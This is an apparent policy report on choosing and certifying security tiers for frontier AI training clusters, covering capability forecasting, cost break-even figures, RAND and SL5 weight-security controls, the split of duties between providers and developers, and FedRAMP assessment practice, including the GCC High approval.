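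Outsiders may be able to predict a model's capabilities better from its release date than from its training compute. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six forecasting methods on 38 existing models, using the older models to predict the newer ones. The best method used a model's release date to estimate a general ability score, then predicted benchmark results from that score. Its typical error at the frontier was about 8 percentage points, compared with about 10 for the best method that started from training compute. This difference may not be meaningful, because there were few frontier models to test against and the compute figures left out post-training. Still, the result fits the history of GPT-5. A fixed compute threshold reflects bigger clusters but misses the improvements in training methods that a release date also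 reflects.

The same research shows that a model's test scores depend heavily on the tools it is given. Pimpale and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools, and it solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. The best public set-up they knew of solved 62% with the same model. They forecast that the best models in January 2026 would solve 54% with simple tools and 87% with the best tools, a gap several times larger than the typical forecasting error. Someone who stole a model could build better tools than the developer used in its tests.

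A certifying authority would also have little public data for checking a developer's forecast. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the published evidence, found only seven systems with public data on both resources and capabilities, so the authority would need the developer's private results.

### The previous model and the developer's own limits

Before a training run, a developer's previous model is the most concrete evidence of what the new one will be able to do. The developer has already tested it, perhaps for months, and normally intends the next one to be better. If the previous model needed a high tier, a more capable successor should start there too, and if it fell just short, the successor will quite likely need that tier.

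Predicting a model's capabilities from the developer's previous model works less well when the developer is new and has none, or when training methods change. Someone who judged GPT-5 by GPT-4.5 and the planned amount of pre-training would have underestimated it. Developers also sometimes train a smaller model because it is cheaper to run, and basing the tier on the previous flagship could then set it too high.

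Deciding what is too dangerous for the lower tier is a separate problem. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and stricter release controls. California now requires large frontier developers to publish and follow such a framework, and New York will do the same from January. A certifying authority could read a developer's thresholds before the training run and ask how close its previous model came to them.

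Using those thresholds directly would be unwise because each company defines its own and can change them. A developer could reduce its hosting costs by reclassifying a capability as less dangerous, and two developers with equally capable models might end up in different tiers. The authority would need a common definition, and could use the company frameworks as evidence of what developers consider workable.

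Under its framework, OpenAI applies extra safeguards to models it rates High for certain risks, and it has given that rating as a precaution when tests did not give a clear answer. In July 2025 it rated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer, High for biological and chemical risk. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

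In both cases OpenAI had a finished model that it could test as much as it liked, and it still could not exclude the higher risk. A developer that has only a plan and a set of curves will be less certain. The precedent does not settle how to choose a host, though. Adding safeguards to a product at launch may annoy customers and slow down a release, but moving a training run to a more secure facility, or constructing one that turns out to be unnecessary, could cost far more.

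### Three rules for assigning the tier

The authority could start each run at the highest tier it might plausibly need. Every checkpoint would then have strong protection from the beginning, and nobody would have to interrupt the run if a test produced an alarming result. But more secure buildings are more expensive, and work would be slower because engineers at a highly secure site can't copy files or install software as freely. The effect of this policy also depends on how likely a need must be to count as plausible. If a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough, every large run will need the top tier, and developers will compete for the few sites that qualify.

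A training run could begin at a lower tier and move to a higher one when tests on a checkpoint show that the model has become dangerous. This approach bases the decision on the best evidence, tests of the actual model, and saves money on every run whose model turns out to be less capable than its developer hoped.

Evidence that a model is dangerous comes after it has become dangerous, and a thief may copy the checkpoint in between. Raising the security tier later cannot protect a copy that has already been stolen. Even a checkpoint that passes every test may be worth stealing, because a thief could finish training it. In Epoch's illustration, pre-training accounts for $20 million of the $22 million total. A thief who took the model at the end of that stage would save about nine-tenths of the cost, but would still need the data and expertise to finish training.

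Existing certification schemes are also too slow for a host that needs to move up a tier, since assessments can take months. Some protections are part of the building, such as shielding against emanations, the stray signals that equipment gives off. The Foundation for American Innovation lists control of emanations among the measures that data centre standards rarely cover well enough outside classified sites. A host could hardly install shielding around running machines halfway through a training run.

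Finally, the rule would give the developer a reason to test late or with simple tools, because a bad result would mean a costly interruption. Setting the trigger well below the dangerous level would help, since the host could start moving while the model was still fairly harmless. But this works only if the ability grows gradually, and some abilities appeared suddenly in the tasks that Lourie and colleagues examined.

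A training run should start at the lower tier, but only at a site already built for the higher one. The building, networks and vetted staff would be in place and approved by an assessor, but engineers would work under looser daily rules until tests showed that the model needed more protection. The host could then tighten the rules in days, without moving the run. The developer would also have less reason to avoid tests that might lead to a higher tier, because a bad result would disrupt its work less.

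The weakness of this rule is that the developer still pays for most of the high tier. The developer saves only the running costs and the inconvenience, and accepts some risk of theft in exchange. That is worthwhile when strict rules would slow researchers down badly and are unlikely to be needed, but not when the building accounts for most of the expense, because the developer has already paid for the protection and might as well use it.

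### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation can show when starting high is worth the money. It uses four quantities:

- p is the probability that the run will turn out to need the higher tier.
- C is the extra cost of starting high.
- D is the expected loss that starting high avoids if the higher tier proves necessary.
- S is the cost of a late step-up, including the delay to the run.

Starting high costs C whatever happens. Starting low costs nothing extra if the model stays below the line, and D + S if it does not, so its expected cost is p × (D + S). Starting high is the cheaper choice when

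p > C / (D + S)

The following figures are invented to show how the formula works. Let C be $200 million, D $1,250 million and S $250 million. Then

200 / (1,250 + 250) = 0.133

and the developer should start high if it thinks there is more than about a 13% chance that the run will need the higher tier. To justify the lower tier, it would have to be about 87% sure that the model will not become dangerous enough.

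A developer can estimate C from construction bids and S from the price of idle chips. D is much harder. It is the harm that would follow if someone stole the weights, multiplied by how much starting high reduces the chance of theft. Both numbers are guesses, and changing them moves the answer a very long way:

| Reduction in the chance of theft | Harm from a theft | D | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
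| 5 percentage points | $1 billion | $50 million | 67% |
| 1 percentage point | $25 billion | $250 million | 40% |
| 5 percentage points | $25 billion | $1,250 million | 13% |
| 20 percentage points | $25 billion | $5,000 million | 4% |
| 5 percentage points | $500 billion | $25,000 million | 0.8% |

The harm in the top row, $1 billion, is the property damage above which SB 53 treats a risk from a frontier model as catastrophic. In that row, the developer should start at the low tier unless it is fairly confident that the model will be dangerous. In the bottom row, it should start at the high tier even if the chance of a dangerous model is only one in a hundred. Reasonable people could defend either row, so an authority cannot use the formula to find the right tier. The formula is mainly useful for making the authority state its assumption about D, where most of the disagreement would be.

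The formula also shows why the developer should not choose the tier alone. The developer pays C and S, but people outside the company would suffer most of the harm from a stolen model. If the developer counted only $50 million of D as its own loss, it would arrive at the 67% in the top row, even if the full loss to society were $1,250 million and the correct answer were 13%.

The calculation changes if the site already exists. Suppose that $150 million of the $200 million is for the building and equipment, and $50 million is for running under strict rules. Starting high then costs only the $50 million. A quick step-up would also reduce the other two costs, say to $600 million for D and $25 million for S. The break-even falls to 50 / (600 + 25), or 8%. With these figures, a ready site strengthens the case for starting high more than the case for starting low and waiting. If running under strict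 rules costs $150 million instead, the break-even rises to 24% and the result reverses.

For a run meant to surpass a model already close to the dangerous level, p is probably above 13%, because new abilities are hard to forecast and OpenAI has often been unable to rule them out after training. The sensible default for such a run is to start at a high tier and let the developer argue for a lower one. Many other runs can reasonably start lower. A thief would gain almost nothing by stealing a model no better than those anyone can already download, so a higher tier would add little protection of value.

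## Security requirements for a training cluster, and who must meet them

After an authority chooses a tier for a training run, someone has to turn that tier into requirements for particular machines and decide which company must meet each one. Rules written for ordinary cloud services only partly apply, because a training cluster moves data differently and the provider and the developer often control different parts of it.

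### How a training cluster differs from an ordinary cloud

Ordinary clouds put most of their security equipment where traffic enters and leaves, because attackers usually come in and stolen data goes out that way. In a training cluster, most traffic stays inside the building, because it consists of chips exchanging adjustments to the model. Guo and Tomlinson describe two layers of network that carry this traffic. Fast links such as Nvidia's NVLink connect the chips within a rack, and a network such as InfiniBand connects the racks. These networks usually save time by letting one machine read and write another's memory directly, bypassing the operating system, where most security software runs.

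The Foundation for American Innovation found that training clusters' networks lack the points where existing standards expect a defender to inspect or block traffic. An intruder who controls one machine may therefore face few obstacles in reaching others, and dividing the cluster into isolated segments would slow training.

Control of the management plane gives more power than control of any single machine in the cluster. Each server has a baseboard management controller, a small computer that runs independently of the server's operating system and lets administrators restart the server, change its start-up settings and install firmware remotely. Guo and Tomlinson list several known weaknesses in these controllers, including insecure remote access. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a break-in here can spread across the whole cluster, and it recommends isolating the management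 networks and giving them the strictest protection on the site.

Firmware, the low-level software inside components such as network cards and accelerators, is a problem mainly because malicious versions can survive a fresh operating system and even a new disk. Guo and Tomlinson point out that an attacker can plant malicious firmware after renting a whole server as "bare metal", with no provider software between the customer and the hardware. That firmware could then threaten the server's next customer. Accelerator memory that the provider has not properly cleared can also expose one customer's data to another.

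If someone tampers with a training run, the developer needs a clean checkpoint from before the intrusion, which may be weeks old, but every old checkpoint it keeps is another copy that could be stolen. The developer may also struggle to distinguish tampering from hardware faults, because faulty chips sometimes produce wrong arithmetic without raising an alarm. Investigating may require stopping the cluster, which is expensive. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system, with strong controls to limit who can read it and detect any changes.

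Guo and Tomlinson analyse threats and offer some general remedies, but they do not list requirements that an assessor could check. NIST does not appear to have published a final version yet, or the companion work on buildings, supply chains and staff. The most specific requirements now available come from private organisations.

### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five groups by their resources and skill and describes a security level to match each. A host at a given level should probably be able to stop the matching group and the weaker ones.

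| Level | Strongest attacker the host should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The last step, to SL5, is very large. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by the non-profit SL5 Task Force, compares an SL5 attacker to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Such an attacker also has access to state infrastructure that took decades to develop.

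RAND based its work on published sources and interviews with 32 experts, including government security staff and people from frontier AI companies. It roughly averaged the experts' opinions to estimate which attackers can carry out which attacks, though the experts sometimes disagreed sharply. RAND treats its five groups of attackers as points on a continuum. Each security level is therefore an informed judgement about what would probably work. Nobody has shown by experiment that an SL4 site stops the attackers it is designed to stop.

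The RAND scale covers only the theft or copying of weights, so a host could do well on it and remain open to sabotage. It also leaves out the methods a developer uses to train its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) provides a separate five-level scale for these, because a valuable idea can leak through a few lines of code or a short conversation. Its top two levels could require isolated facilities and limits on remote work and travel. Most of those duties would fall on the developer, because its researchers know the methods wherever the chips are, and certifying the host can do little to stop leaks through them.

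### Why SL5 takes years to prepare

The SL5 Standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. An overlay keeps the catalogue's wording and adds instructions for a particular use. The draft contains 43 controls in 10 of the catalogue's families, such as access control and personnel security, but these are only a small part of what SL5 would need. Thiergart and colleagues started with the controls that take longest to put in place, and they expect a complete version to include most of the controls in existing high-security baselines.

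The building takes years to construct because much of the protection is in its structure. The standard borrows from US rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, and shielding must stop radio signals from escaping. The standard also bans windows unless safety codes require them. The racks that process the most dangerous models need their own shielding. The power wiring must include protection against spies who use the machines' electricity consumption to infer what the machines are doing.

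Hardware takes years because the chip designer has to build in some of the protections. Vetted staff are also slow to find. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting. Only people at the highest level could enter a protected area without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. That takes 336 hours of work a week, or about nine full-time employees, before holidays and illness. Staff at this level would also have to escort repair technicians from outside companies, and hardware in these clusters may fail every day. The task force doubts that private vetting is good enough against a leading state and says governments may have to help.

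It aims for frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 in 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. A developer that began planning only after finding that a model was dangerous would be far too late.

SL5 security looks more achievable for models that have finished training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 sites for running them and concludes that companies could build these today with proven technology. The sites would have fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. These restrictions would be hard to apply to training because engineers keep changing the code.

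### Four SL5 controls in practice

One of the most useful controls, numbered SC-7(10), limits how fast data can leave. The standard puts the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only code the organisation has tested and signed. Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps the outgoing traffic, so that copying the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the theft. The time needed is simple to work out:

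time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes / speed in bits per second

A model with one trillion 16-bit weights takes up two terabytes. The speeds below are illustrations, because the task force has not yet settled on a limit.

| Outgoing speed | Time to copy two terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days |

At the slowest of these speeds, the enclave could still send out about 20,000 words of plain text a second, enough for a good deal of research. But a thief who could first compress the weights to 4 bits each would need only 46 days. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit also works only if the model is much larger than the output researchers need. Anything too big for the connection has to leave on encrypted drives, so the people who handle the drives need watching too. The standard requires two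 people, at least one of them vetted to the highest level, to approve operations on the weights.

The control on buying equipment, SA-4, covers the accelerators. The buyer's contract must require chips that can prove their identity, block unauthorised code, encrypt the data they exchange, and prevent the server they sit in from accessing their memory. An intruder who took over the server then still could not read the weights. The chip designer has to include these features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory.

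Current chips don't fully meet this requirement. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of their memory protection, and commercial chip makers do not claim that their products resist physical attack. A host can't fix either problem itself. It can press its suppliers, but they are few and have plenty of other customers. An authority that adopted this control today would have to accept a substitute or certify no providers.

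SC-8(1) and SC-29 together require all traffic between buildings to pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data. The devices must use encryption modules validated to Level 3 of the federal standard FIPS 140-3. An assessor could confirm most of this by inspecting the equipment and its validation records. It is less certain whether two devices are enough, and the task force lists the security of long-distance links against leading states among its open questions.

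### Matching the levels to certification tiers

The lower levels of RAND's scale can be roughly matched to security tiers that governments already use. The matches below are judgements, not official equivalences.

| RAND level | Nearest existing tier | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | FedRAMP Class A or B; EU basic | Little or no testing by skilled attackers |
| SL2 | FedRAMP Class B or C; EU substantial | No specific protection for weights or checkpoints |
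| SL3 | FedRAMP Class D; lower end of EU high | Insiders with access to weights; traffic inside the cluster |
| SL4 | Possibly the upper end of EU high | No requirement to withstand a state |
| SL5 | None | Most of the controls described above |

Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the full version of the SL5 Standard on Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department tier for cloud services that handle classified information. That tier includes the FedRAMP High baseline, so their plan suggests that a host meeting FedRAMP's strictest requirements has some of the foundations of SL5 but is still well short of it. Most official work on AI security starts from a lower baseline. An outline by NIST (2026) for securing predictive AI systems, for example, assumes only a moderate-impact one.

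The table can't be used in reverse to infer a RAND level from a certification. A high FedRAMP class does not by itself show that a service can resist a leading state attacker, because the class mainly measures how much evidence the provider supplies. Two Class D services could differ by a RAND level or more. The table omits Australia's levels because they grade how much control the government has over the provider, and a host needs to be under such control at every RAND level where a hostile owner is a realistic danger.

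The authority could still use the existing tiers as a minimum. A host that wanted an SL3 certificate might first have to meet the FedRAMP Class D requirements, which would cover routine matters such as patching and logging. It would then have to meet a separate list of requirements for the cluster and let skilled testers attack it.

### Dividing the work between provider and developer

Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in shared data centres. Users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights protected, and operators want protection from malicious customers. In *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a commentary reprinted by Mondaq, the law firm Wiley interprets the NIST draft as making security a shared responsibility but placing more emphasis on operators. That emphasis is reasonable for the building and the management plane, which customers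 can't access, but it works less well for a developer's passwords.

A sensible rule is to give each duty to the company that can change the thing in question, and to make the certificate holder show that no duty is left over. Applied to the three usual arrangements, the rule gives roughly this division:

| Duty | Rented shared machines | Dedicated cluster at a provider | Developer-owned site |
|---|---|---|---|
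| Building, guards, power and cooling | Provider | Provider | Developer |
| Management plane and firmware | Provider | Provider, with notice to the developer of major changes | Developer |
| Keeping other customers out | Provider | Provider, mostly in the management plane and outer network | Developer, if it has tenants |
| Storage for checkpoints | Provider | Provider | Developer |
| Keys and permissions for checkpoints | Developer | Developer | Developer |
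| Training code and data | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Vetting staff | Each for its own | Each for its own, to the same standard | Developer, including contractors |

The provider has the most responsibility when customers share machines. The developer can't see who used a server yesterday or who is using the one next to it, so the provider must clean the firmware and memory between customers and prove that it has done so. This arrangement could suit a modest training run at a low tier. It probably couldn't meet SL5, because a weight enclave runs only the minimum of approved software, which excludes other customers' work.

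A dedicated cluster removes most of the risk from other tenants, but the provider's administrators may still be able to install firmware on every machine that holds the weights. Guo and Tomlinson recommend confidential computing, in which hardware uses encryption and a protected area of the chip to shield data even from the provider's staff. If this worked perfectly, the developer would need to trust the provider's staff less and the chip maker more. Current chips have gaps in this protection, so the provider's administrators still need vetting as strict as the developer's.

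A developer that owns its site is solely responsible for security there, but compliance is harder to check because no outside provider has a reason to object if the developer cuts corners on security to finish a run sooner. The SL5 Standard would let the organisation's own chief security officer approve the building, although the task force asks whether self-approval gives real assurance. A government certificate would need someone independent to make that decision.

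Many thefts would involve both the developer's and the provider's responsibilities. Suppose an attacker steals the login of one of the developer's engineers and uses it to download a two-terabyte checkpoint from a dedicated cluster. The developer failed to protect the login, and the provider let the data leave, though it might reasonably answer that customers download large files all the time. The developer therefore needs to state in advance how much data should ever leave, and the provider needs to enforce that limit. The certificate could require them to record the limit and name the person who can raise it.

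### What the certificate covers

The division of duties helps only with machines that the certificate covers. FedRAMP's Minimum Assessment Scope includes a machine if it is likely to handle or affect federal customer data, regardless of where it is or who owns it. The same test applies to services from other companies.

The test would apply to training if the authority replaced "federal customer data" with the weights, the checkpoints and whatever else it wanted to protect. The accelerators, the checkpoint storage, the software that schedules the work, the servers that distribute firmware, and the accounts that can change permissions would all be in scope. Power and cooling would be too, since Guo and Tomlinson note that an attack on them can shut down a data centre. An authority concerned only with theft could leave out equipment that affects only availability, which would reduce the assessor's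 work.

FedRAMP favors a narrow boundary, and whether a provider can draw one depends largely on its choice of management plane. If the same management systems control both the training cluster and twenty ordinary data halls, an intruder could reach the model weights through any system that can take over those controls, so all such systems belong inside the boundary. A separate management plane for the cluster would cost more to run but would leave the assessor much less to examine.

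Australia's Hosting Certification Framework certifies by facility. It distinguishes a provider's core capabilities, meaning the hosting it is certified to supply, from its supply chain, meaning what it depends on others for, such as a landlord's building or a supplier's backup power. Certification by facility gives customers clear information about a particular site, but less about a service that runs at several sites at once, as training runs increasingly do.

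### A run spread over two sites

Large developers may spread a training run over several data centres because no single site has enough power. According to Guo and Tomlinson, Microsoft connects data centres in different places with dedicated fibre-optic cables to train a model across them. They warn that such links could let attackers intercept or alter the traffic.

In a hypothetical case, a provider owns Site A and leases Site B from a property company, which also runs Site B's power, cooling and front gate. A developer rents both sites as one cluster. Each site trains its own full copy of the model's weights on different data, and the two sites regularly exchange weight updates over a fibre link owned by a telecoms company.

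A FedRAMP-style boundary would include both sites, because both handle the weights. It would also include the link between them, the encryption devices at each end, and the management plane that controls the two halls. The property company's power and cooling systems would be included if availability is in scope. Its front gate would be included regardless, because a guard who admits the wrong person affects confidentiality. The provider would hold one certificate for the whole service and would have to produce evidence about a building it doesn't fully control.

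If certificates were issued by facility, Site A might hold one and Site B might not. Site A's certificate would do little for the developer, since a thief could steal the same weights from either site. At Site B, the accelerators and storage look like core capabilities, while the property company and the telecoms company look like supply chain. Control of the front gate is harder to classify, but physical access is central to hosting, so an authority would be wise to treat it as core even when a landlord employs the guards.

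The SL5 Standard would be the strictest of the three, and the run could not go ahead as designed. Each weight enclave must be in a single facility, and enclaves at different facilities may not connect directly by network. The adjustments for a model with a trillion weights can take up two terabytes, as much as the weights themselves. The sites could exchange them in 16 seconds over a link of one terabit a second, but it would take about six months through a gateway limited to one megabit a second. Thiergart and colleagues mention reinforcement learning in which couriers carry the adjustments between sites once a day on encrypted drives, but they call the idea speculative. For now, a developer that expects to need SL5 should plan on one very large site.

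At lower tiers, the two-site run can work if the authority combines both governments' approaches. It could draw the boundary by function, as FedRAMP does, and require each building inside it to meet the run's tier separately, as Australia's approach implies. Site B's lease would need to give the provider some unusual rights: to bring assessors into the plant rooms, to vet the guards, and to be told before the building is sold. A landlord has no particular reason to grant these rights once the chips are installed and the tenant can't easily leave, so the provider should get them before it signs the lease.

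## How compliance is assessed, and how far the result can be trusted

The US and Australian schemes use different methods to check whether a provider meets the requirements. Neither has a procedure for assessing a cluster that holds files the assessor should not be able to copy.

### The assessment in order

A provider must be listed on FedRAMP's public Marketplace before applying. It then submits a package that describes the service, explains how it meets each applicable rule, and includes a real or sample copy of the reports it will send to customers.

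Under the rules FedRAMP released in June 2026, the provider of a Class C service can apply with an assessment for about three months after the assessor finishes it. For about six months after that, the assessor can update the assessment by reviewing what has changed. The provider then needs a full new assessment. Hardware in a training cluster breaks daily, so even three months is long enough for the provider to replace many of the machines the assessor examined.

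FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) uses a firewall to illustrate the difference between verification and validation. The provider first shows that the firewall rules are in place, preferably by letting the assessor see how its systems install them. The provider then shows that the firewall blocks traffic, perhaps with counts of blocked connections. Where appropriate, assessors must also review the underlying code. The provider may offer a representative sample of machines if it explains how it chose them.

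According to FedRAMP, assessors no longer recommend for or against approval when FedRAMP makes the decision itself. Instead, they report what worked, what failed and what is still in dispute, then join FedRAMP's own review to explain their findings. They also may not enforce "ghost rules", which are demands that FedRAMP's written requirements don't contain. This protects providers from arbitrary requests, but it would make gaps in a new rulebook for training hosts more serious. An assessor who noticed old checkpoints in poorly guarded storage could report the risk, but could not call it a violation unless a written rule covered it.

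FedRAMP (2025) reported that it was taking 30 days or less from submission to authorisation. Australia's certifying authority or its authorised team takes three to six months on average. The two figures are not really comparable, because a provider applying to FedRAMP has normally had most of the testing done before it submits. The Australian Department of Home Affairs does not announce failures, so a customer reading the public list cannot tell a host that failed from one that never applied.

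### What automated checks can show

Much of the work in a 20x assessment concerns the Key Security Indicators. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires the provider to manage its machines' settings automatically and review them for drift from the approved settings. Another limits each user and device to the resources it needs. A third requires a central log that resists tampering.

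Providers in higher classes need more automated methods for checking each indicator, and those in Class D need at least four per indicator. On a training cluster, one method might compare every server's start-up settings with the approved version each hour, and another might scan the network for services that should be switched off. Similar tools could list everyone who can read the checkpoint storage and raise an alarm when someone new gets access.

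Extra methods help only if they fail for different reasons. If four methods each miss a certain fault one time in ten, and the misses are independent, all four will miss it one time in ten thousand. But if all four get their data from the management plane, an intruder who controls it can give them all false readings. FedRAMP's rule sets the number of methods but doesn't require separate sources of data. A scheme for training hosts should require at least one independent source, such as equipment that measures traffic on the cables leaving the building.

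In October 2026, FedRAMP linked its indicator on restricting network traffic to SC-7(10), the control that the SL5 Standard uses to cap outgoing data. The indicator requires only that machines be "appropriately configured" to limit traffic. A provider could presumably meet that requirement with a connection fast enough to send out a two-terabyte checkpoint in half an hour.

### What an assessor has to inspect or attack

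Most of the indicators concern software, accounts and procedures, which suits services that run in another company's certified data centre. The older Rev5 type covers buildings and hardware more fully. FedRAMP lists the controls that an assessor must test every year in each class. The list includes physical access for Classes B, C and D. It adds firmware integrity and red-team exercises, in which specialists imitate a real attacker, for C and D, and the handling of insider threats only for D. Assessors can leave other controls for up to three years, although FedRAMP prefers them to test everything each time.

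RAND expects even an SL3 site to stop insiders, so a training host would need insider tests at tiers well below the top. The assessor could give a tester an ordinary technician's badge and account and see how far the tester gets before anyone notices. The assessor could also watch staff replace some broken machines and follow the discarded drives to the shredder.

Malicious firmware is hard to find by sampling. If an attacker has tampered with k servers, and the assessor examines a randomly chosen share f of the cluster, the chance of missing all the tampered servers is about

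(1 − f)^k

If 10 servers in a cluster of 10,000 carry malicious firmware, an assessor who examines 500 servers at random has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of missing all ten. To reduce that to 5%, the assessor would have to examine about 2,600 servers, or 9,500 if the attacker had tampered with only one. Sampling works far better for widespread faults. If a tenth of the servers had the same bad setting, a random sample of 50 would miss it only about one time in 200.

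Chips that can prove which firmware they are running would help a great deal, because software could then check every server. Specialists would still have to take some servers apart to make sure the proofs are genuine.

Guidance for auditing AI clouds has begun to appear. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026), which covers topics including keeping customers apart, logging and supply chains. Some of its steps call for tests, such as checking whether customer-facing interfaces enforce logins and limit the rate of requests. Many others involve only examining policies and procedures. The steps on filtering a model's inputs and outputs are more relevant to a released product than to theft from a training cluster.

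### Testing a host without handling the weights

An assessor who can read everything in the cluster is one more person who might steal the model. None of the government schemes discussed here was designed to address this problem, but some fairly ordinary techniques would help.

The simplest approach is to do the most intrusive testing before the training run begins, when there is nothing valuable on the machines. Testers can then open servers, copy firmware and try to break into the storage. Once training starts, they would need to read only settings and logs.

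Later attack tests can use a decoy, a file of random numbers that the developer makes the same size as a checkpoint and stores with the same permissions. If the red team gets the decoy out of the building, it could probably have taken the real weights too. The test is useful only if the security staff cannot tell which file is the decoy. To check a real checkpoint for tampering, the assessor can compare cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file that change if anyone alters it but do not reveal the weights.

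For most other checks, the provider's own engineers could type the commands while the assessor watches. The assessor should choose the machines and the timing, because a provider that controls a demonstration can hide problems. ProPublica, a US news organisation, reports that in December 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against a former employee of the consulting company Accenture for misleading agencies about the security of a cloud platform. Prosecutors allege that she told colleagues to conceal the "true state of the system" during demonstrations for assessors. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which does not face charges, says it reported the matter to the government itself.

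The assessor's notes also need protection, because a detailed account of a host's weaknesses would be very useful to a thief. At high tiers, the full findings should probably stay on site, with only a summary leaving.

### The approval of Microsoft's GCC High

In 2026, ProPublica published an investigation into FedRAMP's approval of GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data. The reporters used internal FedRAMP memos, emails and meeting minutes, and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors.

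The Justice Department approved GCC High in early 2020, after an outside assessment and its own review. When the product reached FedRAMP that April, reviewers asked for diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers, starting with the email service. They never received the level of detail they wanted. FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023, after 480 hours and 18 technical sessions. That is about twelve weeks' work for one person, spread over more than three years, so the reviewers seem to have lacked information rather than time.

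Microsoft and Justice Department officials objected, and a new FedRAMP team restarted the review in 2024. It reviewed only two of GCC High's many services. It found problems with how Microsoft looked for and fixed vulnerabilities, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised the product on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks. The team wrote in its summary that refusing would affect several agencies already using the product.

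Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation throughout and has met the conditions. Its representative in the talks said FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, so something was always missing. Former reviewers replied that Amazon and Google routinely supplied that kind of detail. The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, did not answer questions about GCC High but said the programme now has stronger oversight.

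Some of this account comes from anonymous former staff, but the documents support the main points, and Microsoft acknowledges the long dispute. The case shows that FedRAMP approved GCC High because agencies had come to depend on it, even though FedRAMP's own reviewers could not vouch for it. It does not show that the product's encryption was faulty. A training host could easily be approved for the same reason. If a developer starts a run during the assessment, refusing the certificate a few months later would mean stopping a very expensive project, so the authority should finish its assessment before the run begins.

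The GSA also told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide. When a host trains models only for private developers, no government agency makes that decision, so an authority certifying such hosts would have to make it.

### Whether certified services are more secure

In 2023, Chinese state hackers broke into GCC, the cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud, and stole emails from the commerce secretary, the US ambassador to China and others. According to ProPublica, FedRAMP had authorised that service too. The breach shows that FedRAMP authorisation did not guarantee protection against a capable state, though FedRAMP had never promised that. One breach is also weak evidence about whether certified services are safer than uncertified ones.

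The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has examined FedRAMP several times. GAO's *Agencies Increased Their Use of the Federal Authorization Program* (2019) found that authorisations by 24 agencies rose from 390 to 926 in about two years, though 15 of the agencies did not always use the programme. These figures do not measure how well FedRAMP worked.

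FedScoop's *Agencies fall short implementing FedRAMP requirements for cloud vendors, GAO finds* reports on a 2023 audit of 15 cloud systems at four departments. All 15 had FedRAMP authorisations, but most did not meet key programme requirements. Homeland Security agreed with GAO's recommendations, while Agriculture, Labor and Treasury neither agreed nor disagreed.

GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026) examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies. Auditors questioned officials and checked their answers against documents. The agencies fully monitored the security of only three of the eight systems. They could not show that they had reviewed the provider's security reports for two systems, or collected and reviewed the audit logs for three. The Transportation Department met all of GAO's criteria for both its systems, so the criteria were achievable. Veterans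 Affairs agreed with the recommendations, the State Department neither agreed nor disagreed, and the Small Business Administration did not comment.

GAO warns that its sample does not represent the whole government. It also examined how well agencies supervised their providers, not whether the providers were secure. FedRAMP relies on customers to read the evidence that providers send them, but half of the agencies in the sample did not show that they had done so for every system. The audit is still relevant to training because a developer in a hurry to finish a run might be no more diligent than those agencies.

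A better test would compare break-ins at certified services with break-ins at similar uncertified ones. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, so there is no good evidence on whether certification predicts security. A fair comparison would be hard to make because services that hold government data attract more capable attackers, and certified providers have extra duties to report incidents.

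### Who pays the assessor

FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* traces the use of private assessors to the program's founding memorandum of 2011. The provider hires and pays the assessor, so an assessor that criticises its clients too harshly may lose business.

The GCC High case offers some evidence of this. A former reviewer told ProPublica that Microsoft's assessors, Coalfire and later Kratos, privately admitted that they could hardly get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share confidentially any criticism they were unwilling to put in an official report. These warnings were useful to FedRAMP, but an assessor that will criticize a provider only in private is not very independent.

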